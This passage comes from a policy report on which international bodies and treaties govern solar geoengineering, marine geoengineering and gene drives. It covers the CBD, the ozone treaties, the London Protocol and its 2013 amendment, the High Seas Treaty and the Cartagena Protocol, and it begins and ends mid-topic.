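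COP17 then met in Yerevan in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major negotiating texts, and biodiversity and climate change was on the agenda. The Convention on Biological Diversity's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), reports nearly 50 decisions. Its list of scientific topics includes synthetic biology and marine biodiversity but not geoengineering. A draft from the second week, the Convention's *Marine and coastal biodiversity and island biodiversity* (2026), reaffirmed the Cali marine decision and so, indirectly, X/33.

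These documents do not show whether the final Yerevan decision on biodiversity and climate change mentioned geoengineering. If it only repeated the draft's preamble, the legal position is the same as in 2010. The position is also unchanged if the decision did not mention geoengineering, because a COP decision does not expire when a later meeting does not repeat it.

### The ozone treaties

The strongest binding rule comes from the treaties that protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set general duties, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 added limits on particular chemicals. Both have 198 parties, including the United States, China, India and Russia. They are relevant because sulfate particles provide surfaces on which chlorine left over from old refrigerants turns into forms that destroy ozone. Other particles could also affect ozone by changing the chemistry or circulation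 of the stratosphere.

Article 2 of the Vienna Convention requires states to control, limit, reduce or prevent activities under their jurisdiction "should it be found" that these are likely to have adverse effects by modifying the ozone layer. Ruddigkeit and colleagues point out that Article 3 also requires states to cooperate in research on such activities, and that the annexes extend this duty to climate effects, economic information and national laws. They conclude that parties must assess solar geoengineering and report on it.

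The treaty does not specify who must make the finding that triggers Article 2. The obvious candidate is the Montreal Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel, which reports at least every four years and gave stratospheric aerosol injection its own chapter in 2022. In 2023, the parties formally noted that such injections might harm the ozone layer and acknowledged that the subject needed further assessment. Few other bodies have near-universal membership, a binding duty and a standing panel of scientists who already study the question.

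But the duty applies only to ozone. A government might choose a particle, a height and a season that largely spared the ozone layer and still weaken a monsoon. The Montreal Protocol's most effective tool would also be hard to apply to solar geoengineering. Its parties can tighten limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the decision binds even the parties that voted against it. Sulfur dioxide is not on the list, and adding it would take an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Limits on production would also make little sense for a gas that power stations, ships and smelters already emit by the tens of millions of tonnes a year. The parties would have to regulate where people release it, which the Protocol was not designed to do.

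### The climate convention and the Paris Agreement

The 1992 UN climate convention does not clearly cover solar geoengineering. Its stated objective is to stabilise the concentration of greenhouse gases, and aerosols would not remove those gases. Under the convention, mitigation means cutting emissions or enhancing the natural stores that absorb them, so reflecting sunlight does not count. Calling it adaptation is also awkward, because adaptation normally means adjusting to a changed climate.

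The Paris Agreement of 2015 complicates this a little, because states agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. A government could argue that aerosols serve that goal. But states also aim under the agreement to balance greenhouse gas emissions against removals, and they express their pledges mainly in those terms. A country that cooled the world by half a degree with aerosols could not subtract anything from its reported emissions.

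The convention's one useful duty is in Article 4, under which parties should use methods such as impact assessments to minimise the harmful side effects of their measures against climate change. That duty could apply to an aerosol programme if its sponsor presented it as such a measure. But nobody has a procedure for applying it to geoengineering, and the parties have never adopted a voting rule, so they too depend on consensus. Membership has also weakened, since the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 and announced that month that it would leave the convention and the IPCC.

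### Scientific bodies

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) coordinates the exchange of weather and climate observations among 187 states and six territories. It is the body best qualified to judge how aerosols would affect rainfall, and its members run many of the stations and satellites that would detect a large injection. Ruddigkeit and colleagues argue that any system for deciding on deployment would have to use this expertise or duplicate it. But states have given the WMO no regulatory power, only the task of describing and assessing the weather. Members must do their utmost to carry out the decisions of its congress, but those decisions concern matters such as measuring and sharing data.

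The IPCC, which the WMO and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988, reviews published research on climate change. Governments approve its summaries line by line, so they have trouble disowning the findings. Its reports have covered solar geoengineering for years. But the IPCC does not run experiments or give permission for geoengineering, and under its rules it avoids recommending policies. It could tell governments what models predict for a region's rainfall, but they would still have to decide whether the risk was worth taking.

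### UNEA and the Security Council

The UN Environment Assembly (UNEA) includes every UN member state and its remit covers solar geoengineering, but its resolutions are not legally binding. Governments normally adopt them by consensus, which they failed to reach on solar geoengineering in both 2019 and 2024. UNEA governs the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which can commission assessments, convene experts and support national governments. States rejected a powerful world environment organisation, leaving UNEP able to encourage other agencies to act but not to direct them.

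The UN Security Council is the only candidate that could order a state to stop solar geoengineering. If it found that an aerosol programme threatened international peace, it could impose sanctions or authorise force, and every UN member would have a legal duty to comply. It would not need to show that the programme broke an environmental treaty, and in principle it could act within days.

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. These five are among the states best able to run a large aerosol programme. A permanent member has to abstain on proposals for the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party, but it may veto sanctions against itself. The Council could therefore restrain a medium-sized country without a powerful ally, and probably nobody else. It has also been reluctant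 to treat the climate as its responsibility. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft that would have made climate risks a regular part of the Council's work on conflict, although twelve members voted for it.

The table applies the five questions about a mandate to each body.

| Body | Does it cover solar geoengineering? | Members | Can it bind states on this? | How it decides | Assessment and enforcement |
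|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD | Yes, if biodiversity may suffer | 196 parties, without the United States | General treaty duties only; X/33 is soft law | Consensus | Assesses effects; relies on reports by governments |
| Climate convention and Paris Agreement | Unclear; both focus on greenhouse gases | Nearly all states; the United States has left Paris | General duties only | Consensus | Reviews reports on emissions; no procedure for aerosols |
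| Ozone treaties | Yes, if the ozone layer may suffer | 198 parties, with the United States | Yes, to prevent harm to ozone | Consensus, or a special majority on listed chemicals | Strong science panel; compliance system built for listed chemicals |
| WMO | Yes, for effects on weather and climate | 187 states and 6 territories | No | Two-thirds majority | Observes and assesses; cannot enforce |
| IPCC | Yes, as a scientific subject | 195 governments; the United States has announced its exit | No | Consensus | Reviews published research |
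| UNEA | Yes, as an environmental subject | All 193 UN members | No | Usually consensus | Can ask UNEP for assessments |
| Security Council | Only as a threat to peace | 15 members, acting for all 193 | Yes | Nine votes and no veto | Sanctions or force |

The bodies that know most about solar geoengineering have no authority to decide whether anyone may use it. The ozone treaties come closest to combining knowledge with binding law, but they cover only one side effect, damage to the ozone layer. DSG's *Addressing Solar Geoengineering within the CBD Framework* responds to this fragmentation by proposing that the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) take the lead in assessing risks. This would suit the CBD's mandate, but the United States has not joined the treaty.

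### Is there a gap in the law?

Ruddigkeit and colleagues tested the common scholarly description of solar geoengineering as ungoverned by identifying which institution already deals with each possible harm. They matched ozone loss to the ozone treaties, changes in weather to the WMO, and damage to ecosystems to the CBD. For conflict between states, they named the Security Council and ENMOD, the treaty against hostile environmental modification. For harm to people, they named human rights law and cited an advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council that in 2023 judged the development of these technologies incompatible with human rights standards.

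The researchers found that most of the main harms fall under some existing institution. They distinguish a gap, where no rule or institution covers a harm, from a deficit, where one exists but has missing members, slow decisions or weak enforcement. They find many deficits and few gaps. They add that deficits are common in environmental law and that a new treaty on solar geoengineering would probably have them too.

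They also argue that existing rules make it easier to restrict solar geoengineering than to authorise it. Their argument relies on Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account other relevant rules that apply between the parties. If states created a body to approve aerosol injections, it would have to take into account their duties on ozone, biodiversity and human rights. It could not claim that its own rules prevailed because they were more specific, since that principle applies when two rules regulate the same subject, and these treaties serve different purposes. States could give the new body priority over all other treaties, but they have almost never done so. A body that only prohibited injections would not face these conflicts, because leaving the stratosphere alone does not threaten ozone or wildlife.

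The mapping corrects an exaggeration, because a government planning to inject aerosols already has duties under several treaties. These treaties cover the harms, and the ozone panel could advise the government on ozone, the WMO on rain and the CBD on species. But no body has the authority to decide whether the government may begin. Reynolds and Ghosh use "gap" to mean the lack of a procedure for making that decision. The other group of scholars uses the word differently, and both descriptions are correct.

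The claim that the law leans towards restriction is less secure, because it depends on a ban never conflicting with another treaty. If research showed that modest cooling could save coral reefs, a state might invoke its duty to conserve them against a ban. Ruddigkeit and colleagues exclude this possibility by citing the CBD's preamble, which refers to attacking the causes of biodiversity loss "at source". But a preamble helps to interpret a treaty and imposes no duty, and the importance of treating causes does not rule out treating symptoms as well.

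Their example from the courts also shows that judges can apply several bodies of law together and still not reach an answer. In 1996 the ICJ considered whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons, and it applied both the law on the use of force and humanitarian law, without letting either displace the other. The judges could not reach a definite conclusion for extreme self-defence, in which a state's survival is at stake. A court might be similarly unable to decide whether a country could lawfully use aerosols that it claimed to need to survive a heat emergency.

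All three researchers have also contributed to the academic campaign for a non-use agreement, so they have reason to welcome the conclusion that the law favours restriction. This does not weaken their account of the treaties, which anyone can check.

### What UN experts and UNEP have recommended

Two recent UN documents address the missing procedure. The first is a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists whose views do not commit the UN. The Board found no specific international legal framework for large-scale deployment. It acknowledged that several treaties contain relevant provisions, but found that none is designed to address the technology's global effects. These findings are close to those of Ruddigkeit and colleagues, but the Board emphasizes what is missing.

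The Board declined to choose between a moratorium and more testing, because large outdoor tests could cause the harm they are meant to study. It pointed to the precautionary principle and to two possible institutions. One was a forum of scientists, politicians and others that would work towards principles and standards, "and eventually regulations", and could help monitor tests and disclose who funds research. The other was a global scientific review that would compare the risks of intervention with those of continued warming and include poorer countries and Indigenous communities. Neither would have the power to stop a deployment, though both might make it harder for a government to claim it hadn't known the risks.

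UNEP published its working paper on 12 May 2026. Its first key finding was that solar geoengineering is not "a viable climate response". The paper listed dangers including sudden termination, geopolitical instability and a commitment lasting generations, and it noted that a few rich countries control most of the research and funding. It still favoured further modelling and "transparent, internationally supervised research", some of it outdoors, with "careful, inclusive and globally coordinated oversight".

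These passages come from the critical post by Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the mapping. The critics welcome the first finding but say the recommendations contradict it. UNEP itself conceded that field experiments are limited in scope and cannot resolve uncertainty about the global climate. The critics think the worst risks are political, and that better data on how droplets grow will not determine who sets the world's temperature or what recourse a harmed country has. They also fear that research will make deployment more likely, a danger UNEP mentioned too.

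The critics are right that research cannot supply a procedure for deciding, but it can still be useful before one exists. Governments enforcing a ban, for example, would need instruments to detect secret injections and scientists able to trace them. The critics would not restrict ordinary atmospheric science, so the practical dispute is over outdoor experiments and work aimed at deployment.

A second objection is about who decides. UNEP repeatedly called for "inclusive" governance and participation, but Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues argue that a government or community can take part in every meeting and still have no power to refuse. They also reject UNEP's contrast between people who want stronger governance and people who "wish to silence discourse", because they think advocates of non-use have widened the debate.

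The point about participation concerns the working paper's main weakness, but UNEP could not have fixed it because it has no power to give an exposed country a vote on another country's use of aerosols. The critics want UNEP to support a non-use agreement, which its mandate allows. Governments would still have to negotiate the agreement, and those with the aircraft and money to deploy aerosols could decline to join.

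## Does any body have authority over geoengineering at sea?

States have gone further in regulating geoengineering at sea than in the stratosphere, mainly because they already had treaties against dumping waste at sea. In 2013 the members of one such treaty, the London Protocol, adopted an amendment that would require governments to ban commercial ocean fertilisation and license research project by project. As of 2026, the amendment has not taken effect because too few members have accepted it.

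### When is adding iron dumping?

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, runs the secretariat for the two treaties on dumping at sea. Members of the London Convention of 1972 ban the dumping of certain dangerous substances and license the dumping of everything else. Members of the London Protocol of 1996 ban all dumping except for a short list of materials, such as dredged mud, that a government may license. States intend the Protocol to replace the Convention eventually, but only 55 have joined it, while 87 belong to the Convention. The United States belongs only to the Convention.

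Both treaties define dumping as deliberate disposal at sea from ships, aircraft or structures. They exempt matter placed in the sea for a purpose other than "mere disposal", such as moored scientific instruments or cables, provided the placement is not contrary to the treaty's aims.

It was unclear whether the exemption covered iron fertilisation. A company that pours iron into the sea to feed plankton is not trying to get rid of the iron, so it could claim the exemption. Opponents could reply that a bloom that uses up nutrients and oxygen is the sort of harm the treaties exist to prevent. The question became urgent around 2007, when companies were planning to fertilise the ocean and sell carbon credits.

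The parties to both treaties answered this question in a joint resolution in 2008. They agreed that ocean fertilisation falls within the treaties' scope and that governments should allow it only for "legitimate scientific research". Such research counts as placement, which is exempt from the definition of dumping. Any other fertilisation counts as dumping because it is contrary to the treaties' aims.

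The 2008 resolution is soft law, but it interprets a word in a binding ban, which gives it more force than the CBD's invitation in decision X/33. Iron sulfate, the usual fertiliser, is not on the Protocol's list of materials that governments may license. A Protocol member that follows the resolution must therefore forbid a commercial project. A private group still released iron off Canada in 2012, although Canada belongs to both treaties.

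In 2010, the parties adopted an assessment framework to define legitimate research. A national authority first checks whether a proposal is genuine science. If it is, the authority assesses the environmental risks and how the researchers would manage and monitor them. The national government then makes the decision without needing approval from any international body.

### How the 2013 amendment works

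The amendment would make this guidance law for the Protocol members that accept it. Under its central rule, the new article 6bis, members "shall not allow" anyone to place matter in the sea for a marine geoengineering activity listed in annex 4, unless the listing lets governments issue a permit (IMO, *2013 Amendment to the 1996 Protocol*, 2013). The only activity listed so far is ocean fertilisation, which governments may permit only for research. It covers any activity, however small, done mainly to stimulate plankton growth, except ordinary fish farming and the creation of artificial reefs.

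Listing a technique in annex 4 brings it under control, and article 6bis does not apply to unlisted techniques. Governments would still have to decide whether an unlisted technique counts as dumping, as they did with iron fertilization before 2008. The IMO's overview, *Marine geoengineering*, gives nearly the opposite account, describing annex 4 as a "positive list" of methods that may proceed once proven safe.

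To get a research permit, scientists must show that the experiment will add to knowledge and explain why they cannot reasonably get the answer another way. They must submit the plan to peer review, commit to publishing the results and secure funding for the whole programme before starting. They must also describe the site and the material, and predict the effects, including those on other countries. If the information is too poor to determine the likely effects, the government must stop considering the proposal. Otherwise, it may issue the permit only if the project keeps pollution as low as practicable and is consistent with the Protocol's aims.

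The government must also consult other countries that the experiment might affect, and it "should" seek their consent, whereas customary law requires only consultation in good faith. But "should" does not make consent a requirement, so a neighbour that refuses it cannot block the permit. Governments should also consider advice from independent international experts, but they need not follow it.

The condition on financial gain has proved the most contentious. Under annex 5, nobody should make a financial gain directly from the experiment or its results, although researchers may accept payment for services and may later profit from patents. A company that sells carbon credits for its own trial would probably fail this condition. There is a good reason for it, since a company paid by the tonne benefits from overestimating the tonnes removed. But it would also exclude a source of funding that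 many start-ups rely on. The Sabin Center's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025), a post from Columbia Law School on marine carbon dioxide removal, reports that the parties disagree about commercial activity.

### Nine acceptances out of 37

The amendment takes effect once two-thirds of the Protocol's members have accepted it, and then only for those that have. The Protocol has 55 members, so 37 must accept. *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (Dixon, 2025) lists nine that had: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Three of them had accepted it in the previous year. If three more accepted every year, the amendment would take effect in a little over nine years. If membership grew to 60, the amendment would need 40 acceptances.

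Part of the reason is the procedure. In 2009 the parties adopted a separate amendment to let countries export carbon dioxide for burial under the seabed. Governments with storage projects had a practical reason to accept it, but it had only 15 acceptances by late 2025. The parties got round the delay in 2019 by allowing countries to apply the export amendment provisionally, and twelve have done so. Provisional application is less useful for the 2013 amendment, which restricts countries instead of allowing something they want to do, because it would bind only governments that were already willing to be restricted.

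Governments may also see little urgency, because the 2008 and 2010 resolutions already cover ocean fertilisation and commercial interest has moved to other methods. Accepting the amendment can also mean passing a national law, which can be awkward. Germany, for example, banned all marine geoengineering except research on ocean fertilisation, according to the *Feeder Report 2026* (2026) by OSPAR, the commission that protects the north-east Atlantic. It is now revising the law so that scientists can study other techniques.

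### Alkalinity, seaweed and brighter clouds

OSPAR reports that the number of start-ups working on marine carbon removal roughly doubled between 2015 and 2020 and again by 2025, to more than fifty. Most are interested in adding alkaline minerals to seawater or in growing seaweed and sinking it. Some sell credits even though no one can yet reliably measure the carbon removed.

In 2022 the London parties chose four groups of techniques to evaluate first: adding alkalinity, sinking seaweed and other biomass, brightening marine clouds, and making the sea surface more reflective with bubbles or particles. A year later, according to IMO's *45th Consultative Meeting of Contracting Parties to the London Convention*, they agreed that activities other than legitimate research "should be deferred". This agreement was a recommendation and did not add the techniques to annex 4.

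An attempt to go further failed in 2024. The Sabin Center's *Upcoming Developments in International Governance of Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024) describes a draft resolution urging governments to act "on a voluntary basis" to limit alkalinity and biomass projects to research. Ocean Visions, which promotes research on ocean-based climate measures, asked the parties not to act on the draft and warned of a "direct negative impact" on research in its *Statement on Proposed Marine Geoengineering Resolution at the 46th Consultative Meeting* (2024). The parties issued another general statement instead.

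Dixon reports that governments are also still debating whether they can legally extend the list, since this would mean amending an amendment that is not yet in force. If they can't, they may have to wait for 37 governments to accept rules on iron before making binding rules on the techniques companies are now testing.

At their October 2025 meeting, the parties spent more time on marine geoengineering than on anything else. IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering* sets out further work, including a plan to win more acceptances, a new draft resolution, options for listing the techniques and a common interpretation of the clause on financial gain. The parties were also preparing assessment frameworks for alkalinity, biomass and reflective surfaces. The working group was due to report in October 2026. OSPAR's report from that year still puts the number of acceptances at nine.

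Adding cloud brightening to annex 4 would give the Protocol some control over solar geoengineering. Dixon lists the other three techniques as candidates for the annex but describes cloud brightening as still under consideration. Cloud brightening also fits the wording of Article 6bis poorly, because the article covers placing matter "into the sea", while a cloud-brightening ship sprays salt water into the air and the salt only later falls into the sea.

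Article 6bis also does not cover a pipe that discharges from land, because it applies to ships, aircraft and structures at sea. In a trial in Cornwall, the company Planetary Technologies added alkaline material to the sea through the local wastewater system. British regulators had powers over that project under national law, but a country with weaker rules could host a much larger one without breaching the article.

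### What the high seas treaty adds

The newer agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, usually called the High Seas Treaty, avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on a list. It took effect on 17 January 2026 and covers the high seas, which make up nearly two-thirds of the ocean, and the seabed beyond national control.

A party planning or licensing an activity there must first screen it if its effects may be more than minor or transitory, or are poorly understood. Almost any sizeable geoengineering trial would meet this test. If the party has reasonable grounds to think the activity may cause substantial pollution or significant harmful changes, it must carry out a full impact assessment, consult the public and other states, and publish the results. These common steps are an advance because the ICJ, in the Pulp Mills case, left the content of impact assessments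 largely to national law. The steps would also apply to pumps that bring deep water to the surface, which hardly "place matter" in the sea.

Experts quoted by Lo (2025), in *Deep-sea geoengineering set for scrutiny, as ocean treaty approval nears*, expect the High Seas Treaty to make marine carbon removal harder. It may slow projects down, but the government sponsoring a project still decides whether to authorise it. Other parties can raise concerns with a scientific body, which can only make recommendations. A party does not need to repeat an assessment if it has already done an equivalent one under another treaty, so the London frameworks may set the standard in practice. Most current trials are close to shore, where the High Seas Treaty has much less effect.

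| Question | London Convention, with the 2008 and 2010 resolutions | London Protocol, with the 2013 amendment | High Seas Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the activity? | Ocean fertilisation; other techniques only if they count as dumping | The same, plus any technique that the parties list | Any technique that may seriously affect the high seas |
| Are the states that matter members? | 87 parties, with the United States | 55 parties, without the United States; nine accept the amendment | More than 60 parties, without the United States |
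| Is it binding? | The dumping rules are; the resolutions are soft law | The dumping ban is; the amendment is not yet | Yes, on the duty to assess |
| How are decisions taken? | Resolutions usually by consensus; permits by governments | Two-thirds vote to change an annex, with an opt-out; permits by governments | Each government decides on its own projects |
| Can it assess, verify and enforce? | Relies on national authorities | National authorities, a compliance group and binding arbitration | Published assessments; a scientific body that can only recommend |

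Arbitration is a strength of the London Protocol. If two members cannot settle a dispute within a year, either can normally take it to a tribunal without the other's agreement, which is impossible under the CBD. Membership is the larger weakness. Each member controls only its own waters, ships flying its flag and ships loading in its ports, so a company could avoid the Protocol by loading in a non-member's port, flying that country's flag and working on the high seas.

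### A model or a warning?

Supporters of the London regime can point out that governments applied their existing treaties on waste to ocean fertilisation soon after commercial plans made the question urgent, without negotiating a new treaty. Governments also wrote a usable test of what counts as research, which the CBD never did for its exemption. Some members, including the Netherlands in 2018, have put the rules into national law without waiting for the amendment to take effect. Dixon's organisation, the carbon capture research programme IEAGHG, told the 2025 meeting that other treaty bodies look to the Protocol for guidance on geoengineering.

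Critics think the regime is failing but disagree about how. The HOME Alliance (2025), a coalition opposed to geoengineering, wants governments to prevent all outdoor marine experiments and supports strong controls under the London treaties. Ocean Visions fears that such controls would stop scientists from learning which methods work. Both have reason to dislike the current regime, under which a careful research team may face years of assessment while a company in a permissive country sells credits for sinking seaweed.

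The record supports copying the rules but not the way the parties tried to make them binding. In 2006 the same parties decided to allow carbon dioxide storage under the seabed, and the change took effect about 100 days later. It was that fast because they only had to change an existing annex, and annex changes bind every member that does not opt out in time. The 2013 amendment added a new article, so it needed 37 acceptances. A future treaty could avoid the wait for acceptances by including a list of controlled techniques from the start and letting the parties extend it by vote. However, governments that wanted to use a new technique could still opt out, and there is no general ban on dumping in the stratosphere to which such a list could be added.

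## Does any body have authority over gene drives?

A binding treaty already in force covers gene drives, which is not true of most forms of geoengineering. The Cartagena Protocol, an agreement under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), applies to living modified organisms (LMOs), which are living things with a new combination of genetic material made by modern biotechnology. A mosquito carrying a CRISPR gene drive clearly qualifies. But governments negotiated the Protocol in the 1990s with genetically modified seeds and grain in mind, so its strongest rules apply when someone ships an organism abroad, and a country has much less control under them over a mosquito that flies across its border.

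### What an importing country can refuse

Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol in January 2000 and it took effect in September 2003, according to Global Issues' *Biodiversity Meet Suggests New Guidelines on Synthetic Biology Amid Persisting Questions* (2024). It has 173 parties. Under its central procedure, "advance informed agreement", the exporter or its government must notify the importing country in writing before the first shipment of a living modified organism meant for release. The notice must describe the organism, the modification and the intended use. The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide. It can approve the import, attach conditions, refuse or ask for more information. The exporter may not treat silence as consent.

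This amounts to a veto, and a country may use it even when the evidence of harm is incomplete. No country has a comparable right to stop another from releasing aerosols or, under the London Protocol, from adding iron to the ocean.

The importing country must base its decision on a risk assessment, which it can make the exporter carry out and pay for. The assessor identifies new traits that might harm biodiversity or human health, estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be, and advises whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. The assessor compares these risks with those posed by the unmodified organism in the environment likely to receive the modified one.

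Under the Cartagena Protocol, shipments to laboratories are exempt from advance informed agreement if the organisms stay in "contained use", which requires a physical structure and measures that effectively limit contact with the outside. The importing country can still demand a risk assessment under its own law. If a government learns of a release that could accidentally spread a harmful living modified organism across its border, article 17 requires it to notify the countries that may be affected and consult them immediately.

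### A release thirty kilometres from the border

Suppose country A breeds gene drive mosquitoes in its own laboratory and approves their release thirty kilometres from country B. Both countries are parties to the Cartagena Protocol. Nobody is exporting anything, so B receives no notice and has no import to refuse. B could argue that the movement is intentional because everyone knew the mosquitoes would cross the border. The Protocol's parties gave this argument some support in 2016, when they described an unintentional movement as one in which the organism crosses "inadvertently". But the Protocol's advance informed agreement procedure assumes an exporter and a shipment, and no international court has applied the procedure to an animal that moves by itself.

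A has some duties before the release. Article 16 requires it to take appropriate measures to prevent unintentional movements, such as demanding a risk assessment before an LMO's first release. Read strictly, this could rule out any drive designed to spread across a region, but the word "appropriate" also allows a looser reading, under which A complies by doing the assessment. In practice, A decides which reading to follow.

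A must warn B only if the mosquitoes are likely to have significant adverse effects on biodiversity, taking health into account. A's regulator would normally approve a release only after finding such effects unlikely, in which case A would have no duty to notify B. B could therefore expect a warning after a laboratory escape or a discovered mistake, but perhaps not before a planned release.

The deadlines also suit seeds better than insects. A country has 270 days to decide, and under ideal conditions an efficient drive could take over a population of yellow fever mosquitoes in that time. Even a slower drive could be spreading through B's mosquitoes before B had decided.

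The laboratory exemption is a problem for a different reason. If a few modified maize seeds escape from a greenhouse, the plants will often die out or stay local. But simulations by Noble and colleagues suggest that if tens of mosquitoes carrying an invasive gene drive escaped, the result could be the same as a deliberate release. Deciding to import the insects may therefore matter as much as deciding to release them, yet the Protocol does not require the exporter to notify the importing country in advance. It is also debatable whether an outdoor netted cage counts as contained use.

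Gene drives also make risk assessment harder. Developers of a modified crop can plant a small plot, measure the effects and scale up. A drive that spreads from a few animals may not allow a small trial, so assessors have to rely on cages, models and experience with other modified insects. For example, companies have released large numbers of sterile modified insects in Brazil and the United States, but their modification disappears when releases stop. The environment "likely to receive" a gene drive could also be the species' whole range, including countries whose wildlife the regulator has never studied.

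A and B could solve much of this by treaty. The Protocol allows parties to make regional agreements that offer at least as much protection as it does, and such an agreement could require B's approval before any release within a set distance of the border. Without an agreement, B can complain to the Protocol's compliance committee, which can advise or help A and recommend a caution but cannot stop the release.

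### Who pays if a gene drive causes damage?

The parties could not agree on liability in 2000, so they postponed the issue. They addressed it in the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, which they adopted in 2010. It took effect in March 2018 and has a little over fifty parties.

Under the supplement, a government must require the "operator", anyone in direct or indirect control of the LMO, to report damage, evaluate it and take reasonable measures to contain or repair it. If the operator fails to act, the government may take those measures itself and recover the cost. The supplement applies to damage from LMOs that crossed a border, even unintentionally, so it covers a modified mosquito that flies into another country.

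Its main weakness is that each government acts through its own officials and courts. If the operator is a research institute in country A, officials in country B can order it to repair the damage but may be unable to enforce the order. Country B must also prove under its own law that the operator caused the damage. Damage means measurable and significant harm to biodiversity, with human health only taken into account. A farmer with a ruined crop would have to sue under ordinary civil law. Governments can choose whether to require operators to carry insurance.

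Money cannot always restore what a gene drive has changed. An operator can clean up a field of modified maize, but there may be no way to recall a gene drive once it has been released.

### The states outside

The United States cannot join the Cartagena Protocol without first joining the CBD. Canada and Argentina signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Australia and Russia did not sign. Several of these countries export modified crops on a large scale, and during the negotiations they resisted rules that might restrict that trade.

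The gap matters less for imports than for releases. A laboratory in California that wants to send mosquitoes to Tanzania still needs any permission Tanzania requires, because Tanzania controls its own border. But if the United States approved a release near Mexico, which is a party, its only obligations to Mexico would be those under customary law and any agreement between the two countries.

Canada, Argentina, Australia and Russia do belong to the CBD, and its article 8(g) obliges them to regulate, manage or control the risks of LMOs "as far as possible and as appropriate". New Zealand, a party to the Protocol, would arguably have to warn Australia if possums carrying a gene drive might reach it, because article 17 refers to affected "States" and not only to parties. If New Zealand gave no warning, Australia could not use the Protocol's compliance procedure.

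### The three conditions of 2018

The CBD's members first agreed on conditions for releasing gene drives at their meeting in Egypt in November 2018. Campaign groups had asked for a moratorium, but in decision 14/19 the members instead called on governments to take a precautionary approach. Governments should consider releases, including experimental ones, only if each case has had scientifically sound risk assessments and measures to avoid or minimise harm are in place, "as appropriate". Where appropriate, the consent of the indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected must also have been "sought or obtained".

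The 2018 decision's wording, "calls upon", is firmer than that of the 2010 decision on geoengineering, which only invited governments to consider guidance. The 2018 decision also has no exemption for small outdoor experiments, so it covers a trial on a single island. But as a COP decision, it creates no new legal duty, and the COP did not name anyone to judge whether a government has met the conditions.

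The consent clause is the weakest of the three. Its wording, "sought or obtained", means that a government could ask a village for consent, be refused and still claim compliance. The clause applies only "where appropriate" and "where applicable" under national circumstances and legislation. It also offers three formulas, "prior and informed consent", "free, prior and informed consent" and "approval and involvement", and the last need not mean the same as the others. A separate paragraph, which InforMEA reproduces, notes an expert group's conclusion that free, prior and informed consent "might be warranted" when a release could affect a community's knowledge, livelihood or use of land and water.

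None of the three conditions requires a neighbouring state's agreement. State A could meet them by assessing the risks, preparing safeguards and consulting its own villages, without speaking to State B's government. A generous reading would also include any affected communities in B, but the phrase "national circumstances and legislation" would probably lead A to consult only its own citizens.

The decision therefore gives governments conditional permission to consider a release rather than imposing a moratorium, and a government can meet the conditions on its own.

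### Watching for new technologies

Gene drives were a new subject for the CBD in 2018, and delegates expected others to follow. They agreed that they needed regular "horizon scanning" for new developments in synthetic biology, the branch of biotechnology that designs or redesigns genetic material and living systems. Third World Network, an advocacy organisation critical of the technology, reports that the parties set up such a process in 2022, under decision 15/31, with an expert group from several disciplines. The group assessed five topics, including gene drives against disease carriers and invasive species, self-spreading vaccines for wild animals, and the use of AI in synthetic biology.

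The process had no power over any project, but it gave governments an early, shared account of a technology before they had to vote on it or license it. At Cali in 2024, the parties did not explicitly continue it. Decision 16/21, published as the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2024), again emphasised precaution, but the work it started was mainly an action plan for training and technology transfer, an independent study, an online forum and a new expert group.

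Choosing experts for such groups is awkward because many of the people who understand gene drives also work on them. Global Issues reports that the group that drafted the risk guidance included a gene drive policy lead at a foundation supporting the US National Institutes of Health. In the 2026 group on synthetic biology, one member disclosed an active patent on gene drive technology, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity (2026). The secretariat judged that none of the disclosed interests prevented objective participation. Disclosure helps, but a government without its own specialists would still find it hard to tell whether a member's advice reflected expertise or personal interest.

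### What the 2024 guidance can settle

The Protocol's parties also met at Cali, where they welcomed new guidance, described as "voluntary" in its full title, on assessing the risks of LMOs with gene drives. *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024), from the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, called the outcome "a turning point" in the discussions. Target Malaria, the research project developing gene drive mosquitoes for Africa, was pleased that the guidance supports case-by-case assessment and that the CBD's secretariat would help countries use it.

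The method at the centre of the guidance is problem formulation. Assessors start with something worth protecting and write down each step by which the gene drive might harm it. For example, a drive might remove most of one mosquito species, a second species might then become more common, and the second species might spread a disease that the first did not. All the steps have to happen for the harm to occur. If assessors put the chance of the first at 50%, of the second (given the first) at 20%, and of the third (given both) at 10%, the chance of the whole chain is

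0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

Breaking the problem up this way shows which experiment would be most useful. If laboratory work proved that the second species could not carry the disease, the assessors could drop that chain. But they can only assess chains they have thought of, and if there are dozens, the total risk could be high even when the risk from one chain is low.

The guidance helps countries estimate the risk, but it does not determine how much risk is acceptable or whose judgment counts when the same mosquitoes live in two countries. Neighbouring countries A and B might agree on the 1% estimate and still disagree about whether to take the risk, because A has many malaria deaths to prevent and B has few.

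### The draft of August 2026 and the Yerevan decisions

Government delegates met in Nairobi from 27 July to 1 August 2026 to draft the synthetic biology decision for COP17. They left much of the draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), in square brackets, which mark wording that at least one government has not accepted.

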